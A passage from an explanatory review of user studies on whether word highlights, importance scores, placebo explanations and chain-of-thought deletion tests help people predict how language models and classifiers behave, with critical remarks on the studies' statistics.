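| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 |

Before seeing any explanations, participants answered correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on incomes. Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by test instead of by data, only the prototype method's 9.53-point gain on altered inputs was significant. These are two of twenty comparisons, and on average one in twenty would pass the usual threshold for significance even if no explanation helped. The estimates for film reviews also had margins of error of 9 to 13 points, so Hase and Bansal could have missed a useful effect.

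One of their examples shows how an explanation can answer the wrong causal question. The model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Participants had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. Anchor's explanation consisted only of the word "bittersweet". That rule describes roughly what happens when the word is present, but not what happens when it is removed. A reader who took it to mean that the positive label depended on "bittersweet" would have predicted the change correctly, but by luck. LIME gave every word it listed a weight below 0.04, which suggested that no edit would matter much. After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 answers right.

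Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods need to distinguish necessary from sufficient factors. Their results don't show whether participants were thinking of necessary or sufficient factors. Participants may predict wrongly because they misread the explanation, or because they read it correctly but it doesn't contain the answer.

People also couldn't tell which explanations would help them. On reviews, participants gave LIME the highest average rating for showing why the system gave its answer, 4.78 out of 7, though it raised their accuracy by only about one point. In the test with altered reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to accuracy.

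### Editing the highlighted words

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 participants test their causal ideas on models that separate real hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants first guessed the model's answer, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in that answer. They could reword the review but not change what it said about the stay. During training, they saw the model's confidence and the highlights change as they typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews.

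Some participants worked with a simple linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and others with BERT. Besides LIME and integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues tried an indirect way of explaining BERT. They trained a linear model to imitate it, which it did on 88.2% of a large set of reviews, and highlighted words by the imitation's weights. One group also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each answer. The table gives the average share of correct guesses, and how far people lowered the model's confidence in the test, in percentage points:

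| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, imitation's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| BERT, imitation's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 |

No explanation reliably improved the guesses, even for the linear model, which researchers often call easy to understand. The word lists clearly helped people edit, with an estimated gain of 14.3 points over no explanation (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). The evidence that the linear model's own weights helped is weaker than the paper suggests, because the gain of about 3 points is reported as significant at the 0.05 level in the text but only at the 0.1 level in the detailed estimates.

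The lists probably helped because, unlike highlights, they showed people which words to add as well as which to remove, and they applied to every review.

Participants' edits are some of the best evidence of how people read highlights. Depending on the method, 43% to 67% of first substitutions and 43% to 57% of first deletions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected if participants had chosen words at random. People behaved as if changing a highlighted word would change the model's answer, which is close to reading the word as necessary. They may have meant something weaker, since they had to start somewhere and the highlights drew their attention.

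With LIME, this approach mostly failed. The words LIME highlighted made up the largest share of first substitutions, 67%, yet during training people lowered BERT's confidence by 10.2 points with LIME, compared with 10.7 with no explanation and 16.5 with integrated gradients. Highlighted words made up a smaller share of all substitutions with LIME, 49%. Participants could see within seconds when an edit had done nothing, so some may have learned to distrust the highlights. Others may have run out of highlighted words to replace.

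### How people reason from marks and scores

Interviews suggest why highlighted words alone do so little to help people predict a model's behaviour. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), all eight participants were confused when they saw only the words that a model used to detect fake reviews. They tried to work out why those words counted. When they couldn't, they ignored the highlights or made up reasons with no basis in the model's behaviour. When a language model then suggested broader patterns behind the words, all eight began to reason about them and compare them with their own judgement. These patterns were conjectures, so readers could also replace their own invented reasons with the language model's.

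Numerical importance scores can mislead people too. *CoAX* (2026) describes how 20 students reasoned from such scores for tables of data. One common approach was to remember earlier cases with similar values for the most important features. Some students learned patterns in the scores and ignored the features' values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. Another student added up the scores of several features and decided that together they outweighed a high sulphate level.

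Studies of images add a difficulty that also applies to text. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that participants took highlighted parts of a picture to be important, but points out that a heat map doesn't show whether removing a feature would lower the score by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), 38 participants expected a relevant feature to be fully highlighted every time it appeared. One reasoned that if the position of an animal's legs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the legs and spine. By the same logic, a reader who sees "refund" highlighted in one sentence but not in the next might decide that the word itself can't matter.

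### Right answers and placebo explanations

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed. This may be partly because studies set people different tasks. Some ask people to predict a model's output, which requires some idea of how the model works. Others ask for the right answer, and people can do well at that without understanding the model, either by following its answers when it is accurate or by reading the text more carefully.

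In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) asked participants to give the correct labels for texts with no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights covered about 10% of the text. Participants were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words, and no slower. The models were almost always right on these texts, so the highlights probably pointed to good evidence. This result is useful to people who label texts, but it doesn't show that participants understood how the model used the highlighted text.

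Even random highlights may help people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting fake reviews. Some participants saw LIME heat maps, some saw similar reviews, and some saw heat maps that coloured words at random. All three improved people's decisions, with estimated benefits of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10 on the scale used in the reanalysis and overlapping margins of error. If random colours help, a study that compares real highlights only with plain text may attribute a benefit to the importance scores when it came from something else, such as closer reading.

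Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, included this check in a larger experiment. They showed 796 people bar charts of the features that counted most in predictions of Airbnb prices. In each of ten comparisons, participants saw explanations of two models and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in practice. Dinu and colleagues had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the correct choice.

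For some participants, the bars had random lengths, as a placebo. The others saw SHAP scores or the weights of one of two simple regression models, ridge and lasso. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for a basic set of 19 features and a larger set that added eight more, many of them empty for a given listing:

| Explanation | Basic set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5 | 60.2 |
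| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Random bars contain no information, so people shown them should have chosen correctly about 50% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people without other information chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with the basic set and six of ten with the larger one, very close to the actual results.

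The explanations look less useful when compared with the placebo than with guessing. On the larger set, SHAP beat guessing by almost 20 points but the placebo by only 9. Ridge was more than 13 points worse than the placebo, so a genuine explanation seems to have led people away from a simple strategy that worked better. The experiment used charts of features and asked which of two models was better, so it didn't test highlighted words or predictions of a model's output. Its use of a placebo is still relevant to studies of highlights. Hase and Bansal, and Arora and colleagues, compared explanations with no explanation, which can't separate the effect of accurate marks from the effect of having marks.

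### Finding the sentence that mattered

Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in this reasoning a later one depended on. Participants answered a direct question about necessity, but it concerned whole sentences and involved no importance scores.

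They took 15 simple mathematics problems and the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for each. To obtain the correct answers, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. Sentence c counted as a cause of sentence t if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁),

where M is the model's next sentence, q is the problem and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would only have written that one again.

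Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded the ratings in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the ratings. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes them always choose the most likely next token, so chance could not explain a change.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. In each question, they had to pick the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, whose deletion would change the target sentence. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Neither a background in science or technology nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference.

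People often agreed with each other on a wrong answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the people chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct 40% of the time, according to the paper's introduction and results. The abstract gives 42%, which can't be right for 25 questions, since 10 correct answers is 40% and 11 is 44%.

The average of 29% also combines very different results for the models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% about Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. The 4,000 answers also all concerned the same 50 questions. If people tend to make the same choice on a question, the result depends heavily on which questions were asked. Fifty independent guesses would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so another set of questions could easily have produced an average noticeably above or below 29%.

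### Is one deletion a fair test?

Readers got some fair questions wrong. In one, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20 to get Charleston's number. Most people chose an early sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep, but the model repeated this fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention made no difference. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Participants seem to have looked for a sentence that contributed to the calculation, when the question asked for one whose removal would change the target. A highlight on "refund" in "refund charged" could cause the same confusion.

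Other questions are less convincing. In a problem about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" changed the next step from dividing 16 by 4 to multiplying 16 by 0.25. The test counts this as a different sentence, though the calculations are equivalent. Participants mostly answered this question correctly, but it shows how small a change could count. The test also stops after one sentence, so it can't distinguish a thought the model abandoned from one it postponed, and it doesn't check whether the final answer changed.

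Running the model at temperature 0 creates a further problem. In a question about the price of drinking glasses, the model finished its calculation and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The supposed cause was its first sentence, "Okay, let's see," because the model stated the total instead when that sentence was removed. Most people chose a step in the calculation as the cause, and it is hard to see how any reader could have known to choose the first sentence.

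The deletion may have had only a slight effect here. Suppose the model was 51% likely to continue with "Wait" and 49% likely to continue with "Therefore", and the deletion reversed those figures. At temperature 0, the whole sentence would change. If the researchers had sampled many continuations, the share starting with "Wait" would have fallen by only two percentage points. Levy and colleagues don't report these probabilities, so readers can't tell how many of the 50 answers depended on such small differences. Repeated runs at a normal temperature would give a better measure. Pawar and colleagues ran each altered input three times, though they tested the factors that models name, not what readers infer from them.

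Single deletions at temperature 0 are therefore a consistent test of one narrow kind of necessity, but a poor measure of how much a sentence mattered. The experiment shows that people can't find the sentences that pass this test just by reading. It gives weaker support to the broader claim that people misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

The implications for highlights are even more limited, because participants had to find the crucial sentence themselves, whereas a highlight based on deletion would have marked it. But readers who wonder what a marked word did will probably rely on the same sense of how a text fits together, and that sense was a poor guide to the effects of these deletions. It may work better for simpler models. Without any explanation, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted a sentiment classifier's output 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing,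 perhaps because people and classifiers both rely on words like "funny".
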